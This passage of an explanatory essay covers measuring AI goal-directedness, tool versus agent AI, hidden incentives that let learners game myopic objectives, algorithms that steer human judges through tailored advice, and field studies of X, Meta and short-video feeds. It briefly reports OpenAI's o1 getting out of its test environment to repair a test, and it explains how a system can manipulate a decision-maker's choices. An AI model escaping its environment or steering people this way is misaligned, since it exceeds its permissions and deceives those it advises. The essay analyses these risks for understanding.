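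The measure is still far from usable on a commercial feed. An investigator would have to run alternative policies in the same environment, since logs alone aren't enough, and the computation may be intractable for large systems. The score also depends heavily on which variables the investigator chooses. Any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score when the variables are its own actions. A system with a strong goal can score low if the investigator leaves out the variable it is pursuing.

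### The case against an objective measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that such problems cannot be fixed and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

Some of their examples are variations on the mouse. If the grid has no cheese, wandering is as good a strategy as any, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves just like one that isn't. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it runs, random and optimal behaviour again look the same. These cases are only a limited objection to MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which gives every mouse in the empty grid a score of zero, as a measure of evidence should when behaviour provides none.

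Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Each description can fit the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which is correct. In the grid experiment, for example, the best-fitting goal was narrower than the one the policy was optimal for. For a feed ranker, "more clicks", "more clicks this quarter" and "more clicks from readers with fixed political views" could predict the same rankings for months, even though a company would react very differently to each.

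Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the standard model has one agent in a world that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice race for the same cheese, each has to predict the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Real recommenders deal with publishers and politicians who adapt to them.

An obvious alternative is to look inside the system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers on the internal activations of Llama 2, a small language model from 2023. The classifiers could distinguish versions that received a training signal on only one word fragment per text from versions that received it on every fragment, even on a dataset the classifiers were not trained on. Xu and Rivera treat sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness, because a system that rarely gets a reward has to plan for it. This is plausible for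 an agent moving through a maze, but much less clear for a language model whose training signal skips most of the words.

Rajcic and Søgaard ran their own test with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers that saw only the networks' weights could not identify which task a network had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network, because many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. This may be true, but the experiment supports it only weakly, because it used raw weights and two artificial tasks. A better classifier, or one given other features, might have succeeded.

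The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. On Dennett's view, a system has a goal if it is useful to describe it that way, and MacDermott and colleagues say their score measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. A measure that depends on the description is good enough for predicting what a ranker will do next month, but a regulator could not use it to ban systems above a certain score, because a company could change the score by choosing different variables.

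A more practical approach is to change the environment and see whether the system adapts. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines a recommender's influence on people as goal-directed if its behaviour would adapt to a change in how its recommendations affect them. If showing outrage no longer gave the news app's readers a taste for it, a ranker that had been cultivating that taste would stop once retrained, but a ranker that shows outrage only because it gets clicks today would carry on. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also changes a language-model agent's environment to see whether the agent still pursues its goal, and combines this test with probes of the model's internals.

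### Tools and agents

If agency makes systems harder to control, developers could try to build systems without it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2011 and called it *tool AI*.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to use or ignore it. Tricking the driver would serve no purpose, because the software doesn't aim to get anyone to take a particular route. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the tool displays the result and the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate these steps in almost all existing software, and probably in very advanced AI as well.

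If one developer can make a system display its result instead of acting on it, another can reverse the change. For example, a chatbot that writes code for a person to run becomes a coding agent once someone lets it run the code itself and feeds the output back to it.

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep turning tools into agents because agents are more useful. Users want directions only as a way to reach their destination. Human approval also becomes a bottleneck as the software gets faster. If human checks take half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. In chess contests that allow engines, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors such as clicking on the wrong square were deciding more of the games.

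Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem will learn more efficiently than one that can't make these choices. Since an agent can choose to only answer questions, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

As Gwern notes, that last argument holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act. It also compares the agent and the tool on the agent's own objective. If that objective is a proxy, such as reading minutes, an agent can beat a tool on it and still leave readers worse off. Another argument is that very large models trained to predict fixed data will continue to supply most of the intelligence, with agents as a fairly thin layer on top, but developers may well build that layer anyway.

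The claim that competition favours agents seems right for tasks where speed matters and mistakes are easy to reverse. YouTube's automated researchers, for example, run far more experiments than its engineers did. The claim is less convincing where one bad action can ruin a company, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could delay adoption. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website about the dangers of superhuman AI, adds that developers can't make a model docile just by wanting it to be, because training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

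A tool may also recommend that it be allowed to act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, describes someone asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be better than any person at carrying out the plan, so an honest answer could be to let it act. The tool can give this answer without any desire for power. The person asking can refuse, but the better the tool is, the more they give up by refusing.

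The engineer Eric Drexler prefers to picture advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a limited job, instead of one agent with its own goals. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* includes a passage in which Drexler writes that he doesn't mean to dismiss worries about agents and that "their importance is assumed, not debated". Limiting each service could make it easier to inspect, but it doesn't determine how the collection behaves. If one service proposes changes to a feed, another tests them and a third installs the winners, together they form the improvement loop from the news app, even though none of them has much agency.

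Google Maps is also less of a pure tool than Karnofsky's description implies. Gwern points out that its directions matter only because huge numbers of drivers follow them, and that in doing so drivers change the traffic that later directions have to predict. How directly software affects the world therefore depends partly on people's habits.

### Hidden incentives

An algorithm causes *auto-induced distributional shift* when its outputs change its own future inputs, as with the drivers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term and examined when a learner with a narrow task starts to use such shifts to its advantage.

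A shift that a system causes can be good. If a collision-warning system works, it will encounter fewer collisions. By contrast, a crash predictor trained in summer does not cause the shift it faces when it snows in winter. A recommender system can change who uses the service or what each user wants. If it predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for half its users and 50% for the other half, its average accuracy is 70%. If the less predictable half leave, accuracy rises to 90% even though the predictions have not improved.

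Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having an incentive and acting on it. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too small, has too little data or is unlucky.

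Many systems are safe only because an incentive is hidden. Driving some users away would make a recommender's job easier, but this incentive doesn't affect what the recommender learns if it counts only the next click. An engineer who changes the training method for other reasons may reveal the incentive without noticing, even if the objective stays the same.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

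To check whether a training method keeps incentives hidden, Krueger and colleagues built a test from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move. In each round it receives the following reward:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
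| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last round, cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −1/2.

Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its present reward, so it should defect. Cooperation fails the test because it gives up reward now to improve a later situation. A ranker does the same when it accepts fewer clicks while it changes a reader's tastes. The basic learner passed almost every time. It used REINFORCE, a standard method that makes actions more likely when a high reward follows them.

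Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. After a set number of rounds, the loop ranks them by their latest reward and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes small random changes to their learning rates, which control how strongly each result affects a learner. The reward stays the same, and each learner is still trained to maximise only its immediate reward.

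With this loop, large populations often learned to cooperate. The reason is visible in the average rewards. A learner that cooperates with a constant probability $p$ earns on average

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - 1),$$

because it benefits from having cooperated last round with probability $p$ and pays for cooperating now with the same probability. This average rises with $p$. Within a round, defecting always pays, so the inner learning method pushes $p$ down. But the outer loop compares whole learners, and a learner that has been cooperating usually has a better reward to show. If the outer loop selects strongly enough, it wins.

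Larger populations made failure more common because they are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner for the loop to copy. Shorter intervals between selections also made it more common. Learners failed even when the loop selected after every round, which a longer horizon cannot explain. In that case, selection still favours cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last round, which tends to raise its reward. A learner that switches to defection gains half a point once and may be copied, but from its next defection it gets −1/2 while the cooperators still get 0.

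In further experiments, Krueger and colleagues separated the two explanations by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that optimised the total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. A longer horizon can therefore reveal the incentive even when training does not copy the best learners.

Pure prediction can fail in the same way. In a second test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other number loses all its randomness in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and can reduce later error by more than that. Learners given ordinary training did not exploit this, but those given population-based training often did. The learner only predicts, so it is a tool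 by Karnofsky's standard.

The individual learners never plan ahead. The long horizon, or something that works like one, comes from the process that decides which learners survive. Chan and colleagues count such cases as an increase in agency, and if they are right, the agency belongs to the learner and the selection process together. An auditor who examined only one learner's code would find a system that optimises only the present reward.

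*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) used population-based training on video games, translation and image generation, with 30 to 45 learners at a time. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), where simulated players learned football, the outer loop that selected among learners also adjusted how much weight each one gave to future rewards. This weight increased during training, so the selection process lengthened the learners' time horizon. A company that runs live trials and keeps the best-scoring ranker has an outer loop too, but it usually compares far fewer versions and selects far less often.

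*Scheming AIs* (2023) warns that an outer loop may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, the process that trains each learner by making small corrections after every batch of data. How much weaker depends on the details, so the test gives a company a reason to examine its own loop but does not predict what it will find.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

The other explanation, correlation, led Krueger and colleagues to try a learner with no outer loop. They used a form of Q-learning that averages the rewards that follow each action, and again set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

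This happens because the learner usually repeats its preferred action and tries a random one only 10% of the time. When it mostly cooperates, its records of cooperation come mainly from rounds after cooperation, where the reward is 0. Its records of defection include many rounds after defection, where the reward is −1/2. If defection starts to look better, the learner switches to it, receives the −1/2 reward a few times and switches back. Both averages stay near −0.07, and the learner never learns that defecting would have been better in any given round.

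The three failures in five runs overstate how common the problem was, since ten runs failed in a larger set of 30 that included these five. Krueger and colleagues also had to start the learner with one made-up memory of a bad defection and with its previous move set to cooperation. Without this help, it always learned to defect. Some failures did persist when they extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 rounds.

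The result shows that a learner told to ignore the future may not do so, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that the problem is more than an oddity. It proves that, under broad conditions, Q-learners that play against each other learn a cooperative strategy instead of constant defection, though this is a different game from playing against one's own last move. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* similarly argues that training a language model on a short-sighted goal does not ensure that the trained model is short-sighted. Developers still use short horizons as a safeguard, as in *MONA* (2025), a training method that combines them with far-sighted approval.

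### The simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, a small neural network chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users who like the top article become more loyal and so return more often. Each time they are shown a top article, their interest in its topic also grows a little, whether or not they click on it.

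Users' interests and the user base therefore change no matter what the recommender does. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built this drift into the simulation and tested only whether an outer loop would increase it. They trained 20 recommenders at a time, selected among them for accuracy every ten steps in one condition and not at all in the other, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and more overall. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

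An accurate recommender shows people the topics they already like, which in this simulation strengthens their interest, so faster drift alone wouldn't show that the loop had revealed an incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop caused less drift than those without it. Extra drift appeared only above 60%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive.

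The interpretation is reasonable, but matching on accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem, because drift makes users easier to predict and accuracy is therefore partly a result of drift as well as a cause. The 60% figure is specific to this simulation and is no guide to real services. The overall pattern held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users could change faster than users' interests.

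### Swapping the environments

Krueger and colleagues also tried to hide the incentive again. In *context swapping*, $N$ learners rotate through $N$ copies of the environment, with learner $i$ in copy $(i + t) \bmod N$ at step $t$. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the extra point now goes to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperation therefore helps a competitor, so the outer loop no longer selects for it. Swapping brought cooperation close to the level of the basic learners in most settings, although it still reached up to 20% with ten learners and selection after every round. Swapping also eliminated the failures of Q-learning.

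In the news simulation, swapping recommenders between copies of the user population didn't noticeably reduce drift when the outer loop was running. The copies start with identical users but diverge as each recommender affects them, so a recommender that moves to another copy gets an audience with different tastes. Without the outer loop, swapping mainly slowed learning. A real company also has only one public, so it couldn't give each candidate ranker a separate copy.

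In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) later ran a slightly modified version of the simulation 100 times. Context swapping looked effective at first because changing audiences slowed the learning. But the varied data eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests drifted further.

They also changed how the outer loop scored the recommenders, so that gains from changes in users' interests no longer counted. Drift fell, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. This supports Krueger and colleagues' explanation more directly than the comparison at equal accuracy does, because they removed only the reward for changing people. But some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose articles at random produced some, because these simulated users always grow more interested in whatever they see.

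## How an algorithm steers decisions that people still make

Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommenders changed their users' interests. A system can also lead a person whose tastes never change to make the decision its objective rewards, if that person takes advice and the system has data on how they use that advice.

In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, the economist Ruqing Xu and the computer scientist Sarah Dean study an algorithm that advises a human decision-maker. They call this person a judge, but it could also be a loan manager or a recruiter. The algorithm sends a recommendation, and the judge combines it with whatever else he or she notices about the case and alone makes the decision. Developers normally train such algorithms to make accurate recommendations. Xu and Dean ask what happens if the training target is instead the judge's final decision.

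### Advice chosen for its effect

Suppose a recruiter scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the recruiter's own estimate for one applicant is 50. The recruiter gives that estimate a weight of 0.6 and the system's advice $a$ a weight of 0.4, so the final score is

$$y = 0.6 \times 50 + 0.4a = 30 + 0.4a.$$

Advice of 0 produces a score of 30 and advice of 100 produces 70. The system can get any score in between by solving for the advice, $a$. If its target is 60, advising 60 yields only 54, so it advises 75. It can't get a score of 80, whatever it advises.

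If the recruiter comes to trust the system and doubles the weight on advice to 0.8, the score becomes $10 + 0.8a$ and its range widens to 10 to 90. Reaching the target of 60 now requires advice of only 62.5. Trust therefore widens the range of scores the system can produce and reduces how far it has to exaggerate, which makes the exaggeration harder to notice.

In general, let $n$ be the recommendation, $x$ everything the system has on the case, $x'$ the part of it that the judge uses, $g(n, x')$ the judge's decision and $f(x)$ the decision the system aims for, with everything rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The system has *full control* in a case exactly when some recommendation produces its target:

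$$f(x) \in \{\, g(n, x') : 0 \le n \le 1 \,\}.$$

A system can fully control a person's judgments even when that person refuses to go beyond certain limits. For example, if a recruiter never goes below 30 or above 70, but the system's targets all lie between 40 and 60, the recruiter's limits make no difference.

Xu and Dean also use a more realistic decision rule, which psychologists developed to describe how people distort probabilities:

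$$g(n) = \frac{\delta n^{\gamma}}{\delta n^{\gamma} + (1-n)^{\gamma}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the judge is to differences in the middle of the scale, and $\delta$ sets how lenient the judge is overall. Suppose a loan manager has $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. If the system reports an applicant's true 80% chance of repaying, the manager treats it as 67% and is too cautious. If it reports 94%, the manager acts as though the chance were 80%. The curve runs continuously from 0 to 1, so the system can get any decision by changing the probability it reports.

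The loan example is fairly benign, since a false report leads to a better-judged loan. In another of their examples, a judge is more lenient towards women, so the system recommends 0.27 for a woman and 0.64 for a man so that the judge's decision is 0.4 for both. The same calculation would work equally well for a target that nobody outside the company would approve of. Xu and Dean call one such use "accountability laundering" because the judge remains answerable for decisions that carry out the designer's goals.

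### Learning a person's rule from honest advice

To do all this, the system needs the judge's decision rule. It could find the rule by sending false advice and recording what happens, but it may not need to.

Suppose two applicants look identical to a recruiter, who would give each of them 50. The system has more data and honestly advises 40 for one and 80 for the other. The recruiter then scores them 46 and 62. The advice differed by 40 points and the scores by 16, so the recruiter gives the advice a weight of 0.4. Subtracting the advice's contribution from either score leaves 30, which is 0.6 times the recruiter's own estimate of 50. These two honest recommendations are enough for the system to work out how to steer the recruiter's score for a third such applicant.

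Xu and Dean prove a general version of this. Their proof requires that the system already have the form of the decision rule, such as a weighted average, and lack only its parameters. It also requires that the past cases vary enough and that the advice sometimes differ between cases that look alike to the judge. The last condition is easy to meet, because the usual reason for buying such a system is that it uses information the judge doesn't.

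The results hold in an idealised world where the judge follows the rule without noise, has no private information, and faces a system that always has the correct target. Xu and Dean describe their findings as a limit on what steering could achieve in the best case. In practice, people can give advice almost no weight. Xu and Dean cite two studies in which risk scores for defendants had little overall effect on judges' decisions, and another in which machine-learning recommendations did not make clinicians any better at choosing antidepressants. But those tools did not tailor their advice to the individual judge or doctor, so the studies provide little evidence of how well a tailored system would perform.

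### When the person expects manipulation

A judge who suspects the system can correct for it. Suppose a judge wants to treat every defendant as though the odds of their turning up for trial were twice what they really are, while the system's target is the true odds. Xu and Dean let the two sides take turns to adjust. For a defendant whose true odds are 1 to 1, the exchange goes like this:

| Round | Who adjusts | System's advice | Judge multiplies the odds by | Decision |
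|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge | 1 to 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | System | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | Judge | 1 to 2 | 4 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 | System | 1 to 4 | 4 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | Judge | 1 to 4 | 8 | 2 to 1 |

Whoever moved last gets their way, and the advice gets further from the truth each time. After many rounds, the system recommends something close to zero for almost everyone, so the judge learns almost nothing from its advice.

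If the system and the judge each anticipate the other from the start, the system can't give every true value its own recommendation, because the judge would work out the true value from it. Xu and Dean adapt a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel about *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free to send and don't bind the sender. In equilibrium, the judge can learn only which of several ranges the true value falls in.

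A simple case shows how coarse the system's messages can get. Suppose the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The system wants a decision equal to the true value, and the judge wants one 10 points higher. The most informative arrangement has two messages, "below 70" and "above 70". If the judge hears "below 70", she takes the midpoint, 35, adds 10 and decides on 45. If she hears "above 70", she decides on 95. When the true value is exactly 70, both decisions miss the system's target by 25 points, so the system gains nothing by switching messages there. Each range has to be shorter than the one below it by four times the disagreement, or 40 points here, which leaves no room for a third range. A disagreement of 2 points would allow five ranges. At 25 points or more, the judge does best to ignore the system.

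Suspicion leaves both sides worse off. If the system had to tell the truth, the judge would hit their own target every time and the system would always miss its target by 10 points. With the two messages, the judge typically misses by about 18 points and the system by about 20. A designer whose users have become suspicious would therefore gain by credibly committing to honest advice, even though the users' decisions would still not be the ones the designer prefers.

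The judge can defend against this kind of steering only by knowing what the system aims for. Xu and Dean don't address how a judge would find out. The recruiter who gets 62.5 instead of 60 has very little information from which to infer the system's aim.

### Steering a whole population

A feed advises millions of people at once, and its operator can try many rankings before settling on one. Performative power, Hardt and colleagues' measure of how far a firm can move its users, takes the most disruptive change the firm could make and averages the effect over everyone. Personalisation raises it because a firm that must make one change $f$ for all $n$ users can't do better than one that may pick a different change for each:

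$$\sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big[d(z_i, z_i^{f})\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \sup_{f}\; E\big[d(z_i, z_i^{f})\big].$$

As before, $d$ is the gap between what user $i$ does now and what they would do under the change. The left side is performative power when everyone gets the same change, and the right side is its higher value under full personalisation. Suppose half the news app's readers would read for 20 more minutes a week if politics came first, the other half would do the same if sport came first, and neither half responds to the other subject. One ranking for everybody would raise average reading time by 10 minutes a week, while separate rankings would raise it by 20.

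Hardt and colleagues prove their version in a market model, in which people must make an effort to meet a standard that the firm sets. For example, video creators lengthen or retitle their videos to get recommended. A creator will do this only if the recommendation, minus the effort, is worth more than the creator's next-best option. A single standard changes the behavior only of creators who fall just short of it, because those who already meet it need do nothing and those far below it give up. A firm that sets a separate standard for each creator can get each one to do as much as they are willing to. Better outside options reduce that maximum, and a service that is no better than the alternative has no performative power.

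If a second platform offers the same service, creators go to whichever asks less of them, so each platform undercuts the other until asking any less would lose it money. If one then raises its standard, its creators move to the rival instead of changing their videos. Neither platform can get creators to change what they make, so performative power is zero. The platforms regain that power if they collude. Feeds seem far from this ideal competition, because people who leave a social network usually leave behind the people they followed there.

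Hardt and colleagues take a minimum figure for performative power from an existing study of search advertising. Moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks each time it appeared. People clicked on the second slot only about 2.3% of the time, so this was a 21% increase. To extend the result to all users, they assume that the ads one person sees don't affect what another person clicks on. The assumption is reasonable for ads, but less so for political posts that people share.

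### X's feed and political opinions

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested how a live feed affects political opinions. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X took no part in the study, which 4,965 people completed.

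About three-quarters of the participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the study tested both switching the algorithm on for people who weren't using it and switching it off for people who were.

Switching it on moved opinions on current issues to the right:

| Users who began on the chronological feed | Stayed chronological | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans rate as important (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% |
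| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

Because a study with many questions will turn up some differences by chance, Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The shift was modest, but it took place over only seven weeks. Switching to the algorithm also made people less likely to cut down their use of X.

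It had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other), although people's views on particular issues did change. These changes seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on participants' opinions. This experiment had 3,759 participants, compared with 1,206 in the other, so a reversal as large as the original shift should have been detectable.

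### Why turning it off did not undo the effect

The algorithm changed which posts people saw. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from political activists were also more common in the algorithmic feed, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of it, compared with 26.7% of the chronological feed.

People then acted on what they saw. Among participants who shared their follow lists with the researchers, 11.7% of those who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't. The difference was clearest for the accounts of conservative activists. Once someone follows an activist, the activist's posts appear in the chronological feed too. Gauthier and colleagues compared people's chronological feeds at the end of the study and found 60% more posts from conservative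 accounts in the feeds of those who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm, although this comparison rests on a small part of the sample.

The algorithm's influence therefore continues after the user switches to a chronological feed. If this explanation is correct, people who have already spent years on the algorithmic feed would benefit less than supporters hope from a rule requiring platforms to offer a chronological option.

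The other possibility is that the two groups differed from the start. Users had to seek out the chronological feed, and those who did were slightly older, better educated and keener on news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits and got similar results, but they accept that a trait they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, might explain part of the asymmetry. The evidence that the algorithm changes opinions comes entirely from these 1,206 unusual users, so the effect may be larger or smaller for other people.

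### Meta's null results

Meta worked with academics on a series of experiments around the 2020 US election. In one of them, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw quite different content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

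Other experiments in the series altered the feed without replacing it. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that cut 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed. Another experiment, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, found that reshared posts amplify political news without detectably affecting beliefs. In CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics concluded that the algorithms strongly shaped people's experience of the platforms, but that changing the algorithms did not sway political attitudes.

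These results agree with those from X more than they appear to. Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they did that. Meta's series did not include an experiment that switched the algorithm on. Studies of people who left Facebook altogether also fit the explanation, because leaving removes the accounts people follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving before the 2020 election reduced support for Trump, although that result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

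The platforms may also differ, and they keep changing. Facebook made emergency changes to its feed after the 2020 election to slow false claims of voter fraud, so part of the study did not test its usual algorithm. Kevin Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, notes that the experiment took place before Instagram shifted to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021. When the results came out in 2023, they described a version of the product that was no longer in use.

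These experiments also cannot detect an effect that reaches everyone. If politicians write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them, people on the chronological feed will read those posts too, so comparing two groups of users on the same platform will miss the effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about Guess and colleagues' study. The paper's own survey found that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets picked by an engagement-based algorithm than after reading ones from a chronological timeline, but participants answered right after each tweet, so the feeling may not have lasted.

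Even a precise null result for one ranking algorithm is weak evidence about the largest effect a platform could have, because the platform could deploy a different one. X's algorithm did not change affective polarisation, but Gauthier and colleagues cite a later experiment on X that did, in which researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down the feed.

### A recommender that learned from a bedtime campaign

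On X, the influence seems to have lasted because users kept following the accounts they had added. An experiment in China suggests that it can also last through what the recommender has learned about each user.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang) describes an experiment on a short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, it raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed, so the clips made up at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user gets in a day.

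The campaign backfired. In a sample of 200,000 people, those assigned to it used the app 14.75% more in the small hours than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Total use was still about 1% higher six weeks later, and late-night use was 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo, Yao and Zhang think that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and so had little data on whether they would like it. The clips supplied that data, and the recommender's next updates changed the feed. Games, anime and sport took a larger share of recommendations during the campaign and in the eight weeks after it, while cars and books took a smaller one. In general, the categories that gained were those that celebrity fans had already been getting. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't choose, did not increase.

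The increase in use is well established because the platform assigned users at random, but the explanation is less certain. Only 18% of users in the campaign group got a clip, compared with 2% of the control group, which implies that one clip nearly doubled late-night use among the people it reached. Something must have amplified the effect, and an adaptive recommender is a good candidate. But if the recommender had detected a taste for celebrities, celebrity videos should have gained the most, and their share of the feed was only 0.6% higher after the campaign, compared with 3.9% for games. Luo, Yao and Zhang also expected celebrity recommendations to change most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of such content. The estimates point that way, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance. The clips may also have worked as advertising for the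 platform. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the full explanation but can't rule it out.

If this account of the recommender is right, the platform's staff controlled the campaign but not its result. They changed one input for a week to reduce late-night use. The recommender was still optimizing for engagement, so it learned from users' responses what would keep them watching.

### Changing people without aiming to

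The experiments on X and on the Chinese platform show that feeds change what people think and do. They don't show that anyone, or any training process, selected those feeds *because* of the changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw a distinction in *Performative Prediction* that helps to keep the two apart. Let $R(\theta, D)$ be the error of a model $\theta$ on data $D$, let $D_0$ be today's data, and let $D_\theta$ be the data that people will produce once the firm deploys the model. The error after deployment is

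$$R(\theta, D_\theta) = \underbrace{R(\theta, D_0)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{R(\theta, D_\theta) - R(\theta, D_0)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

A firm can reduce the learning term by fitting its algorithm to people as they are, and the steering term by making people easier to predict. A team that trains only on old logs optimises the learning term. Live trials measure the sum of the two terms, so a team that keeps the versions that perform best in them also selects for steering.

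Learning alone can still change people's interests a lot. Suppose the news app sets the share of politics in its feed equal to its readers' measured interest in politics. That interest is 30% among readers who see no politics, and it rises by half a point for every point of politics in the feed. The app starts by showing 30% politics. By the next retraining, interest has risen to 45%, so the app shows 45%, which raises interest to 52.5%. Both the share and the interest eventually settle at 60%, double their starting level.

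The objective never rewarded raising anyone's interest. Each retraining just matched the feed to the latest data, and at 60% the data match the feed exactly, so the logs show no sign of a problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a point *performatively stable* and compare it to an echo chamber. They show that retraining converges to a stable point when people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In this example, each round halves the remaining distance to 60%.

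The results from X fit this kind of account. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so a system pursuing immediate engagement could have chosen them without being rewarded for changing opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender gave up early clicks to gain more later, but nobody has reported X's algorithm doing this. The results could also reflect a deliberate preference by the company. Elon Musk had owned the platform for more than six months when the experiment took place, and Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. But they also cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company.

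Changing X's algorithm changed its users' opinions, so the algorithm had some control over those opinions, whatever the reason for the shift. The remedy depends on the reason. If a feed shifts opinions because the shift raises its score, its designers can remove that reward, but removing it wouldn't stop a shift that is a by-product of showing people popular posts.

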